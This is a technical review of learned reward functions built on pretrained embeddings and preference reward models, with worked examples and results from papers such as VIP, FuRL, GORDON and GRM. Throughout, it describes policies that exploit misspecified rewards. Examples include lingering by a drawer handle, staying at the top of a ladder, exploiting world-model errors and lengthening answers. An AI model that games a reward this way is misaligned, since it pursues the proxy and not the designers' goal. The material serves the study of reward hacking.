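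*SIRL* worked from positions, while *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) applies a similar idea to images. It linearly transforms one vision model to approximate human odd-one-out choices, then uses it as a teacher for other encoders. Models originally trained on captions, class labels or without labels all moved closer to human judgements, with relative gains of 21% to 74% on tests from the same dataset. So an encoder's original objective doesn't determine what it can represent after further training.

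A fixed embedding still gives each pair of images only one distance, but people's judgements vary with context. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026), three encoders already aligned with human judgements matched people's odd-one-out choices 57–58% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Versions whose similarities depended on context matched them 67–69% of the time.

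The question people are asked matters for the same reason. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) collected judgements on 250 short clips of pairs of people and told participants to "focus on what the people are doing". Without a similar instruction, few people comparing kitchen photographs would choose the odd one out by which drawer was open. Training on their answers could then push the two drawer states closer together and create the collision the designer wants to avoid.

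### What feedback leaves undetermined

Even if an encoder supplies every relevant feature, the designer usually has to infer the weights from human feedback. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) work out when the weights can be inferred from an evaluator who may be mistaken about what happened.

Let f(τ) list how strongly each feature is present in a run τ, and let u be the evaluator's weights on those features, so the true value is u·f(τ). The evaluator sees an observation o and believes the feature strengths are b(o), so the feedback is u·b(o). Suppose the designer knows f and b but not u. If some vector v satisfies v·b(o) = 0 for every observation, the weights u and u + v produce identical feedback. The values they assign to a run τ differ by v·f(τ), but no amount of feedback on those observations can show the designer which weights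 are correct.

Lang and Forré call the model complete when this difference is zero for every possible run. The model is complete if every f(τ) is a weighted sum of the believed vectors b(o). This condition requires the evaluator to recognise each feature that matters at least some of the time, and in enough different combinations to separate the features' weights.

Completeness in this sense is a requirement on the feedback. The representation must also meet a requirement called covering, which means that it can express the evaluator's values and feedback. This holds if one linear map turns the encoder's vectors into the evaluator's features and also reproduces the evaluator's beliefs. So the representation has to contain the features the evaluator uses, and the feedback has to determine their weights. If a feature is missing, part of the true reward goes into the residual ε, and if it is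 present but the feedback is incomplete, its weight could be anything.

One of their examples concerns code, with four features: security vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. The evaluator rates four blocks of code and believes their features to be

(0, 1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 3, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 1).

The last block contains a vulnerability that the evaluator missed. Since the first entry is always zero, a reward that favours vulnerabilities fits the feedback as well as one that penalises them. If the designer wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything, the last vector becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), and solving the equations gives vulnerabilities a weight of zero.

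One more block, (1, 0, 0, 1), in which the evaluator does notice a vulnerability, is enough to determine all four weights. This works even though the evaluator still misses the other vulnerability, but the designer must know about the miss, which is a demanding condition. Lang and Forré suggest imitating the evaluator's beliefs by prompting a language model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier training checkpoint. They describe this as speculative, and the paper contains no experiments. A more modest lesson is to collect some labels under conditions where people can recognise each important kind of failure. For the drawer, that means filming some runs from an angle that shows which drawer opened.

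### Decoding the concept

Nobody can list every feature an evaluator uses, but designers can test whether a representation captures the ones they know about. They freeze the encoder, fit a linear probe on most of the labelled examples and measure its error on the rest. For video, they should hold out whole runs, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. They should also fit the same probe on an untrained network for comparison, since random networks did surprisingly well in the *SIRL* experiments.

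The encoder fails if its probe does barely better than the probe on the random network, or if its probe fits the training examples but performs at chance on new ones. If a small non-linear network succeeds where the linear probe fails, the information is present but a linear reward can't capture it.

High accuracy can also hide a serious flaw in a probe. In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, a probe that detected only whether some drawer had moved would count the initial policy's wrong-drawer runs as successes. If the policy's other failures moved no drawer, the probe would still be right on about 86% of runs.

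### Matched pairs for the drawer

To find that kind of error, the designer builds pairs of images that differ only in true value. Suppose a simulator produces 100 pairs with the same lighting, camera and arm position (all numbers here are invented). One image in each pair shows the middle drawer moved 60 mm from its starting position, and the other shows the upper drawer moved the same distance. The designer also makes control pairs in which only the lighting changes, and scales all vectors to length 1. The designer then fits a new linear reward head to 60 of the drawer pairs and tests it on the other 40.

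| Invented measurement | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance between right and wrong drawer | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Median distance between two lighting conditions | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Test pairs where the new head prefers the right drawer | 22 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Test pairs where the existing reward prefers the right drawer | 21 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

A linear reward w·φ can differ between two vectors by at most ‖w‖ times the distance between them. With encoder A, the weight vector must have length at least 1/0.04 = 25 to score the right drawer 1 point higher in a typical pair. At that length, a typical lighting change could move the reward by as much as 2.5. With encoder B, the minimum length is only about 6.7, at which a typical lighting change could move the reward by at most 0.33.

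These are worst cases, because the lighting might change the vector in a direction that the reward ignores, so the designer also fits the new head. With encoder A, the head does little better than guessing, so the drawers effectively collide and the designer needs a different encoder or camera angle. Encoder B separates the drawers, but the existing reward ignores the difference, so better labels should help.

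For text, a matched pair could be two answers that are identical except that one contains a wrong number. Designers can also look for collisions they hadn't thought of by listing the pairs of labelled examples whose vectors are closest but whose labels differ.

### Irrelevant details

The reverse test holds the true value constant and changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the lighting, the arm's pose, or an answer's length or tone. The reward fails if its score changes by a large fraction of the gap between its scores for success and failure. A shift that always goes in the same direction is especially dangerous, because training can exploit it in every run.

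*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software for tests of this kind on language-model reward models. In a demonstration on two 8-billion-parameter models, Skywork penalised confident wording and ArmoRM rewarded it. Each result came from only two pairs of texts, so the demonstration shows how the test works but is weak evidence about either model.

### Comparing layers

A network with 32 layers has 32 candidate representations, and the last isn't necessarily the best. In a typical reward model, the score is r = w·h + b, where h is the final activation vector and w is a weight vector. Nadaf projects an earlier layer's activations onto w to see how much of the final preference is already represented along that direction.

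Across about 695 pairs of answers per model, half of the final score difference typically appeared about 90% of the way through Skywork's layers and 64% to 78% of the way through ArmoRM's. An earlier layer might still encode the preference in another direction, so a designer should also fit a new probe at each layer.

The same axis splits the final score exactly into contributions from each component. In both models, the feed-forward part of the last layer was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each category reported. But when Nadaf swapped components' activations between the better and worse answers, contribution didn't predict causal effect. The rank correlation between them averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, and for one helpfulness pair in Skywork, the largest effect came from the first layer. This main result rests on three pairs per model,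 which is enough to warn against treating contributions as causes but too few to estimate how large the discrepancy usually is.

Nadaf also found a cosine of 0.32 between Skywork's reward axis and a direction for verbosity. Adding that direction to the activations raised the score. However, the size of this effect was always about 2.9 times the cosine across the six concepts tested, so measuring the effect adds little information beyond the cosine.

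Language models without a reward head also carry information about expected reward. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, using its activations from before the answer began. Here "reward" means correctness, not human approval. Removing over 99% of the probe's inputs barely changed its performance, and they call the remaining activation coordinates "value neurons".

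The neurons predicted only modestly well whether a model would answer a question correctly. On average across four models and two benchmarks, in 67% of comparisons their score was higher for a question the model later answered correctly than for one it got wrong. Question length alone achieved 62%, and for one model it predicted better than the neurons on both benchmarks. Measuring the neurons at the end of the answer instead gave figures mostly above 80%.

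Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of these coordinates to zero in one early layer at a time. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, compared with 74.6% after removing random coordinates. Factual recall, which they tested in only one layer, changed little. They refer to "causal evidence" in the abstract but call these interventions preliminary in the main text. The chosen coordinates may have unusually large activations, in which case removing them could disrupt reasoning even if they do not represent reward.

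A second group of coordinates tracked changes in expected correctness from one paragraph to the next. Using them to choose among four continuations raised average accuracy on the mathematics benchmark to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random choice. This is a useful test under mild selection, but it doesn't show that the signal would still track correctness if a model were trained to maximise it. The result also comes from the best-performing layer. A designer who compares many layers should choose one on validation data and report its accuracy on separate test data, because the best of 32 noisy results will usually overstate that layer's accuracy.

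### Calibration and unfamiliar behaviour

If a reward is meant to be a probability, it should also be calibrated, so about 80% of the runs that score about 0.8 should succeed. The figures that Xu and colleagues report for value neurons don't measure calibration, because they depend only on the order of the scores. A badly calibrated reward can rank most runs correctly and still make a risky action look better than a safe one.

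Designers should check calibration separately for each known type of failure. Robometer's average score for the initial drawer policy was nearly twice the true success rate. Scaling all its scores down could correct that average, but attempts on the wrong drawer would still score almost as high as attempts on the right one.

The last check before training is to test the reward on behaviour unlike the data used to fit it. For the drawer, this could include runs from an older policy, a policy trained on another reward, and a person deliberately opening the wrong drawer. The reward fails if its accuracy drops sharply, or if it gives confident high scores to runs whose vectors lie far from every labelled example. Tian and colleagues tried a version of this test. They learned the representation from videos of one robot and report that it transferred strongly to a robot with a different shape.

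A reward can pass all these tests and still provide little training signal if it gives nearly the same score to everything the starting policy does. Training will also produce behaviour that no test policy showed, so designers need to keep labelling new runs during and after training.

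## Rewarding closeness to a goal in an embedding

Once an encoder has passed these checks, the quickest way to build a reward from it is to encode the goal and the current state, then reward the policy for bringing the two vectors together. Nobody has to label runs or compare them in pairs. However, the reward depends on whatever notion of closeness the encoder learned, and the designer has to decide whether to reward being close or getting closer.

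### From a goal to a score

Describing the goal in a sentence avoids the irrelevant details of a goal photograph, but may leave out something that matters. Designers can instead average the vectors of the final frames from several successful runs, so that details that differ among the runs partly cancel out. If there are two very different ways to succeed, the average may lie halfway between them and match neither.

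The reward is usually the cosine between the goal vector g, which stays fixed during training, and the vector s of the current camera frame,

R = s·g / (‖s‖·‖g‖),

or the negative distance, −‖s − g‖. For vectors of length 1, ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2(s·g), so both rewards rank states in the same order. They can still train different policies, because the cosine is positive near the goal and the negative distance never rises above zero.

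### Filtering out irrelevant changes

A change of lighting also moves s and so changes the reward. To reduce this effect, *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos et al., 2023) adds a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal. If the goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling", this baseline is "a humanoid robot". The difference between the goal's text vector, g, and the baseline's, b, should then correspond to kneeling.

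After scaling b, g and s to length 1, they take the straight line L through b and g and find the point on it nearest to s, written proj_L(s). The reward is

R = 1 − ½‖α·proj_L(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²,

where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is just the cosine, and at α = 1 only the position along the line counts. Because the step from s to the line is at right angles to the line, the same reward can be written as

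R = 1 − ½‖proj_L(s) − g‖² − ½(1 − α)²‖s − proj_L(s)‖².

The last term is the penalty for being off the line. Setting α to 0.5 cuts it to a quarter.

In an example with b = (1, 0, 0) and g = (0, 1, 0), the third number varies with the lighting. At α = 0, a state at (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a reward of 0.80. If a change in lighting moves the vector to (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), which also has length 1, the reward falls to 0.64 although the robot hasn't moved. At α = 1, the nearest points on the line are (0.4, 0.6, 0) before the change and (0.42, 0.58, 0) after it, so the reward falls only from 0.84 to 0.82. At α = 0.5, it falls from 0.83 to 0.78.

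At α = 1, the projection removes everything off the line, including side effects. If the third number tracked broken plates, a robot that broke a plate on its way to the goal would lose almost no reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes then applies to everything the projection removes.

At α = 1, a vector can earn full reward without much resemblance to the goal. The vector (−0.5, 0.5, 0.71) has a cosine of only 0.5 with g, but it earns the maximum of 1 because the nearest point on the line is g itself. Perhaps no real camera frame has such a vector, but if one does and the policy can reach it, training will favour it as much as the goal. Rocamonde and colleagues can't be sure that the line captures everything relevant, so they treat α as a setting to tune. They found most intermediate values better than 0 or 1.

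### Reward and value

These formulas reward the policy at every step for being close to the goal. Suppose a run lasts up to 50 steps and ends as soon as the drawer is open, and the similarity is 0.9 whenever the gripper is on the handle. A policy that holds the handle for all 50 steps receives a total reward of 45, while one that opens the drawer at step 10 receives at most 10, so training favours holding the handle.

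This is the error of treating means as ends. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, describes it as conflating a state's reward with its value, which is the reward expected to follow from being in that state. Having the gripper on the handle has value because the drawer may soon be open. A similarity of 0.9 might be a good estimate of that value, but the reward function gives it as reward again at every step.

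One of Van Roy's examples comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Researchers fitted a reward to people's choices between short clips of play and trained a policy on that reward. The policy climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can introduce the same error by hand when they reward intermediate steps to speed up learning. They expect the error to do the most harm when the policy can visit high-reward states only rarely but can remain in states with high value and low reward. The drawer task fits this description because opening the drawer ends the run, while the policy can hold the handle indefinitely.

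A more accurate estimate of value would not help. Suppose the reward for each state in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example equalled that state's exact value, and the goal was again within reach about once in 1,000 steps. The best policy under that reward would stay in the penalised intermediate state for any goal reward M above about 1.001.

### Paying for progress

The alternative is to reward the change in similarity at each step. These rewards add up to the final similarity minus the initial one, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. If the similarity starts at 0.5 and reaches 1 when the drawer opens, holding the handle earns 0.4 in total, however long the agent holds it, and opening the drawer earns 0.5.

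Ng, Harada and Russell proved a more general result in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999). Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, called its potential. When the policy moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor. Over a run of T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

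[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets Φ to zero wherever a run ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't control where the run starts, so the additions change the return of every policy by the same amount and can't change which policy is best. This is potential-based shaping.

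Value causes many problems as a reward, but it is an ideal potential. If Φ(s) is the value of s under the best policy, then by the definition of value, the best action in each state earns zero on average from the ordinary reward and the shaping combined, and any worse action earns less. An agent could therefore find the best action by looking one step ahead.

Shaping of this kind can't define a task, because by itself it gives all policies the same return. Something else has to separate success from failure, such as a bonus for success or, as in the drawer calculation above, the similarity at the end of the run. If that similarity is wrong, rewarding progress won't correct it. Suppose the encoder gives an open upper drawer a similarity of 0.95 and an open middle drawer 0.9. A policy rewarded for the change in similarity will still open the upper drawer instead of the middle one, though it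 won't delay on the way.

### Training an encoder to measure progress

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, combined this kind of payment with an encoder trained for the purpose, which they call VIP. For successive camera frames o and o′ and a goal image g, the reward is the reduction in embedding distance:

R(o, o′) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(o′) − φ(g)‖.

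VIP's reward is S(o′) − S(o), where S is the negative distance to the goal. It is the sum of a shaping term, γS(o′) − S(o), and a remainder, (1 − γ)S(o′). The remainder is the negative distance itself, scaled down to a hundredth when γ is 0.99. Neither shaping nor scaling changes the best policy, so VIP's reward has the same one as the negative distance, but it gives clearer feedback about each step.

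VIP learned from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday tasks. These videos don't record actions in a form a robot could copy. Ma and colleagues therefore rewrote the problem of learning a goal-reaching policy for the person in the video in an equivalent form that involves values but no actions. The last frame of each clip serves as the goal.

The embedding distance between a frame and the goal is meant to approximate the discounted number of steps left. This number is the negative of the frame's value if every step before the goal has a reward of −1. The distance d should then satisfy d = 1 + γd′, where d′ is the next frame's distance to the goal. With γ = 0.99, a frame 50 steps before the goal should be 39.5 away from it. One term of the training loss reduces the distance between the first and last frames of a clip, and the other discourages violations of this equation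 between neighbouring frames. Together they should make the distance to the goal shrink smoothly during a task.

A smooth distance matters because at any bump the policy has to lose reward before it can gain more. On videos of people and robots, VIP's distance curves had fewer bumps than those of other encoders. However, a distance trained on elapsed time needn't reflect conditions such as "don't spill anything", as Tian and colleagues showed with their forbidden zone.

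### Stronger search as a test of the encoder

Ma and colleagues tested the reward on 12 tasks in a simulated kitchen, filming each task from three angles and specifying its goal with an image. A planning algorithm generated 32 sequences of actions at a time, ran them in the simulator and shifted towards those with higher reward. With VIP as the reward, it solved about 30% of the tasks.

When they then increased the number of sequences per step, VIP's success rate rose to 44%, but more search often lowered the success rate of the strongest alternative encoders, R3M and a network trained on photographs. With several encoders, the robot also ended further from its goal pose, on average, than it started.

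Few experiments come this close to comparing rewards under equal optimisation. VIP and R3M were tested with the same planner, tasks and type of network, and both had learned from Ego4D. They differed in their training objective and in R3M's additional use of written descriptions. Two encoders trained on much the same videos can therefore respond to optimisation pressure in opposite ways. But even at its best, VIP failed in more than half of its attempts, and the experiment can't rule out a decline at untested search budgets.

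The camera angle may also matter a great deal. VIP's reward correlated strongly with a hand-written reward on 8 of the 12 tasks, but Ma and colleagues counted a task if the correlation was strong from at least one of the three angles.

On a real robot arm, they collected about 20 demonstrations of each of four tasks and used VIP's reward to give more weight to the demonstrated actions that made progress. The arm closed a drawer in 10 out of 10 trials and folded a towel in 9. Plain imitation with the same encoder managed 5 and 2. Weighting by R3M's distances managed 8 and 0 with R3M as the encoder. When they trained the VIP encoder on nothing but the 20 demonstrations, every task failed, so the method depended on pretraining. (There are other ways to learn goal embeddings from scratch.)

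### One sentence per task

Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP to teach a simulated humanoid eight poses, using one sentence per pose and setting α to 0. They had no correct reward to compare with, so one of the researchers watched 100 runs per pose and counted a run as successful if the humanoid held the pose at least half of the time. It succeeded in every run at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of runs at putting its hands on its hips, and in none at standing on one leg or crossing its arms.

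For each pose, they evaluated the version of the policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs. If over-optimisation had been common, choosing policies by their CLIP reward would have exposed it, so the five perfect scores are evidence that the reward remained reliable under this much training. But rewarding closeness at every step suits a task like holding a pose, so these experiments don't test whether the reward would lead a robot to wait beside a drawer instead of opening it.

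The failures seem to come from limits of the encoder or the simulator. A robot with its hands on its hips or its arms crossed looks much like one that is just standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that CLIP couldn't distinguish either pose from standing, which would be a collision. The robot may be physically unable to stand on one leg because its feet are round.

Results also depended on how natural the picture looked. Kneeling succeeded in 36% of runs with the simulator's original colours, 91% with more realistic ones, and 100% when the camera was also moved. In a simpler task, driving a cartoon car up a hill, training failed until the hill and the car had realistic textures.

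The size of the encoder mattered even more. Rocamonde and colleagues trained policies to kneel using four CLIP models, with two training runs per model. The success rate was 0% with the three smaller models and 100% with the largest. They also measured the distance between each model's reward and human labels as √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two. This distance fell smoothly as model size increased, with no sign of the jump in success rate. A designer can therefore use such a correlation to rank encoders, but not to predict whether training will work.

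They describe the method as "remarkably robust" when the model is large enough, but they also list robustness under optimisation pressure as a question for future work. It seems safer to treat robustness as an open question, because the experiments covered eight poses and compared model sizes on only one task.

### Correcting a misleading embedding

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports much worse results on Meta-world, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Policies trained only on the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the camera image and an instruction never succeeded at any of the ten tasks. One policy, told to open a door, moved its gripper to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. Another, told to close a window, stopped just short of it.

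They then assumed that the robot also receives a reward of 1 when it succeeds, and compared several ways to use the cosine alongside this reward. The image-language model here was LIV, whose cosine rose while successes fell in Luo and colleagues' cube-stacking task.

| Training signal (success rates in %) | All ten tasks | Opening a drawer | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 37 | 20 | 50 |
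| Cosine only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success reward plus cosine | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, taking turns with a second policy | 54 | 40 | 80 |
| FuRL | 76 | 80 | 100 |

The average was worse with the unmodified cosine than with no cosine. The cosine had a weight of only 0.05, but it is added to the reward at every step, so a similarity of 0.9 held for 50 steps contributes 2.25, compared with 1 for a success. Fu and colleagues also emphasise that a policy stuck in a position with a high cosine may never learn that success gives more reward.

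FuRL corrects the embedding during training. It leaves the image-language model frozen and adds a small trainable network after each of its two encoders. A ranking loss,

max(0, r(o⁻) − r(o⁺) + δ),

is zero once the preferred frame o⁺ scores at least δ higher than the other frame o⁻. Frames from successful runs should score above frames from failures, and later frames in a successful run should score above earlier ones. Until the first success, FuRL instead ranks frames by their embedding distance to a goal image.

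FuRL trains a second policy on the success reward alone and alternates between the two policies within a run so that the robot can reach a first success. If following the cosine gets one policy stuck, the other can move the arm out of that position. Without this step, the robot never learned to open the door or to press a button from above.

FuRL also improved results with CLIP in place of LIV, raising the average from 38% to 70%. However, a version without a pretrained embedding also did better than the success reward alone, so part of the gain comes from the rest of the method. No variant learned to pick up an object and place it, or to insert a peg. FuRL's advantage was smaller when goals varied between runs, with FuRL at 65% and the success reward alone at 50%.

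Fu and colleagues needed an exact success signal, which most designers who turn to a latent reward don't have. Their results support using an embedding to guide exploration when something else can verify success, but not trusting the embedding to recognise success. Fu and colleagues doubt that larger models alone will remove the inaccuracies.

### Distance plus a success classifier

The more recent *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) uses distance in the embedding only for guidance and recognises success with a classifier trained on the same representation.

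They represent each scene as a graph, with one node for each detected object and links that record the distances between objects. A network converts the graph into a vector z. They train this network on 25 demonstrations per task, so that matching stages of different demonstrations get similar vectors and each vector retains enough information to reconstruct the objects. The goal vector z_g is the average over the final frames. The reward at each step is

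−‖z − z_g‖ + 5·[p ≥ τ],

where p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the task is complete and the bracket equals 1 when p reaches the threshold τ. GORDON pays the distance itself and not its change, but since this term is never positive, staying near the goal costs a little at every step and earns nothing.

One task was to open a box and put two shoes in it. GORDON divides long tasks into stages at the points where the reward changes sharply, and trains a separate reward and policy for each stage.

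| Reward for each stage (success rates in %) | Open the box | First shoe | Second shoe | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 86 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance plus the simulator's success check | 100 | 80 | 80 | 58 |
| Distance plus the learned classifier | 99 | 99 | 95 | 82 |

Distance alone was enough for opening the box but not for placing a shoe, where many unsuccessful positions look almost finished. The learned classifier seems to do better than the simulator's own check, but the check's results varied so much across the five training runs (58 ± 53) that the difference may be due to chance.

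GORDON also deletes the robot from the graph, which prevents the error in the door task, where the arm was in the right pose but the door was still shut. To measure the effect, Protopapa and colleagues divided the average total reward of successful runs by that of unsuccessful ones. These totals are negative, so a lower ratio means better separation. The ratio was 0.76 with the robot in the graph and 0.63 without it. For XIRL, an older method that works from pixels, it was 0.90. When they changed the colours of the scene, XIRL's ratio rose to 1.76, so failures scored better than successes. Recolouring had no effect on GORDON because its graph contains no colours.

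GORDON completed 74% of runs across four long tasks. Policies trained with hand-written rewards for the same kind of stages completed 49%. Older embedding rewards were each used to train one policy for the whole task, and those policies completed no runs, so the comparison with them partly measures the benefit of splitting up the task. The simulator also supplied the exact position of every object, so the tests left out the hardest part of learning from a camera.

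The classifier never learns from failed runs, a weakness that can't be seen in these success rates. Its examples of "not finished" are earlier frames from successful demonstrations. A policy could therefore collect the bonus by finding a wrong arrangement that resembles the end of a demonstration, just as Robometer rewarded the wrong drawer.

### Keeping the learned distance out of the reward

Another option is to learn a distance to the goal but not train the policy to reduce it. Milikic, Patel and Frey (2025), in *VLD*, trained a network on about 3,000 hours of video to estimate how many steps separate the current view from a goal image. They then trained a navigation policy in simulation with the reward

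(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) − c(1 − vₜ) + bonus for success,

where dₜ is the true distance to the goal, vₜ is the fraction of the goal view visible from the robot's current position, and c is a small weight. The policy receives a distance as an input, and the learned estimate replaces the simulator's figure only after training.

With this arrangement, training never rewards the policy for making the learned estimate smaller, so it doesn't encourage the policy to find views that the network misjudges. Errors in the estimate can still lead the robot to act wrongly. The policy reached the goal in 90% of simulated runs when given simulated distances, and in 59% when given the learned ones.

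To reach even 59%, Milikic and colleagues had to train the policy on distances with artificial errors that imitated the network's, such as larger errors when the goal was out of view. A policy trained with generic random errors did slightly better in simulation, at 94%, but fell to 5% with the learned distance. On a real robot, the main policy reached its goal in 22 of 25 trials. A competing system that learned directly from images reached it in 15, although it had done better in simulation.

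Milikic and colleagues also measured how well several learned distances ordered the frames of a route, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. Over 20 steps in unfamiliar simulated buildings, their network scored 0.82, while VIP scored 0.29 as released and 0.55 after retraining on navigation data. Their network design trained with VIP's loss scored 0.73, so comparing two separately encoded images by a simple distance caused much of VIP's disadvantage. When they used each distance in the same policy, distances with higher scores also had higher success rates, and retrained VIP reached the goal in only 15% of runs.

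The training videos had to show purposeful movement. A version trained only on real footage, most of it from walking tours, scored 0.10 on the same test. Milikic and colleagues suggest that people in such videos are often not heading anywhere in particular, so the number of frames between two views is a poor measure of the distance between them. The same problem probably limits every encoder that learns progress from the order of events.

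The approach requires a simulator that provides the true distance to the goal, so it suits navigation better than goals such as honesty, which nobody can measure this way.

### Goals inside a world model's latent states

A single image or averaged vector describes a task such as running poorly, because no single frame shows the task completed. A world model offers another way to express the goal. It also predicts the effects of actions, so a policy can train inside it without moving a robot.

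*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) connects a pretrained video-language model to a world model of this kind. The user describes a task with a sentence or a short video. Another network translates the description into a sequence of target latent states, and the policy earns reward in imagined runs when its latent states resemble the targets. This network can be trained without written descriptions of the robot's videos.

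The target is then a sequence of events that the world model can represent. If the model can turn latent states back into images, the designer can inspect the target before training. A wrong translation, such as a target sequence in which the upper drawer opens, would be visible in those images.

Similarity between latent states can still give too much weight to the wrong features, as *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* found with the position of the robot's arm. Training in imagination also lets the policy exploit errors in the world model. If the model wrongly predicts that a light tap will open the drawer, the policy can match every target state in its imagined runs while the real drawer stays shut. To detect this, the designer has to run the policy outside the model and check whether the drawer opens.

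## Fitting a preference reward model on pretrained features

A distance in an embedding weights each feature by whatever scale the encoder gave it. Designers can instead learn the weights from labelled comparisons, as they do for many chatbot reward models. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and designers fit a reward head to their choices.

### From comparisons to weights

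Write h for the encoder's vector for an answer and r = w·h for its reward. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. To fit the head, the designer minimises the average over all pairs of

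−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

With a linear head, the difference in reward is w·(h_chosen − h_rejected), so any features the two answers share cancel out. Training on a pair moves w in the direction of h_chosen − h_rejected, and moves it further when the current weights gave the actual choice a low probability. A feature that is usually higher in the chosen answer therefore tends to gain weight, whatever the reason it is higher.

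### How length enters the reward

Suppose the two answers in every pair differ only in length, by one unit of, say, 50 words, and people choose the longer one 70% of the time. The best weight satisfies σ(w) = 0.7, so w = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. The reward model is then perfectly calibrated on these pairs.

If the policy then learns to write answers five units longer, the reward rises by 4.2 with no gain in quality. The reward model predicts that people would choose the longer answer 98.6% of the time, although nobody compared answers that differed so much in length. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by (7/3)⁵, or about 69.

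More pairs of the same kind would only estimate the 0.85 more precisely. If people chose longer answers because those answers usually contain more useful detail, the head could put the weight on detail, but only if the encoder represents detail separately from length and the two don't go together in some of the pairs. Otherwise the head uses length as a proxy for detail. Nadaf measured an overlap between Skywork's reward axis and a direction for verbosity, which suggests that real reward models have this problem too.

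### Frozen or fine-tuned features

The designer can freeze the encoder and fit only the head, or let the comparisons change the encoder as well. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried both with Gemma-2B, a small language model. They measured how often each reward model, including their own method, GRM, agreed with the recorded preference on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on two other datasets.

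| Training pairs | Encoder | Same dataset (%) | HHH-Alignment (%) | MT-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
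| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

Training the frozen model on fifty times as many labels improved it by only 1.6 points on its own dataset, so the features seem to be what limits it. This limit is the residual ε in the bound on the loss. The head doesn't explain it, because the frozen model's head was more flexible than the fine-tuned model's.

Fine-tuning removes that limit but needs enough data. With 8,000 pairs, it did worse than freezing on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the new head, whose random initial weights distort the pretrained features early in training. Freezing the encoder is therefore the better choice when labels are scarce and the policy will receive unfamiliar prompts, unless something else protects the features during fine-tuning.

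### Keeping the features useful for writing

GRM is one of three methods from 2024 that constrain the representation during fine-tuning. The experiments with these methods used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they are better evidence of how such constraints work than of how well today's reward models perform.

An ordinary reward model discards the layer that turned the language model's activations into words. Yang and colleagues keep it, attach the reward head to the same activations, and minimise

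(1 − α)·L_preference + α·L_text,

where L_preference is the Bradley–Terry loss and α is 0.01. The simplest version of the text loss, which also worked best overall, is

L_text = −log σ(b·log π(chosen answer | prompt)),

where π is the probability that the model would write the chosen answer and b is 0.1. The activations then have to stay good enough for writing as well as for scoring, which makes it harder for fine-tuning to reshape them around a shortcut such as length.

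Yang and colleagues derive this loss from a game that penalises the reward model for the highest KL-penalised score any policy could get from it. The derivation ties the policy to the reward by an exact formula, but they replace that formula with a separate output layer. The derivation therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee robustness.

To test over-optimisation, they followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), in which a larger "gold" reward model plays the part of the human. It labelled 20,000 pairs for training the proxies and later scored the results. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The divergence from the original policy is

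KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which depends only on n, so every proxy exerts the same optimisation pressure at a given n.

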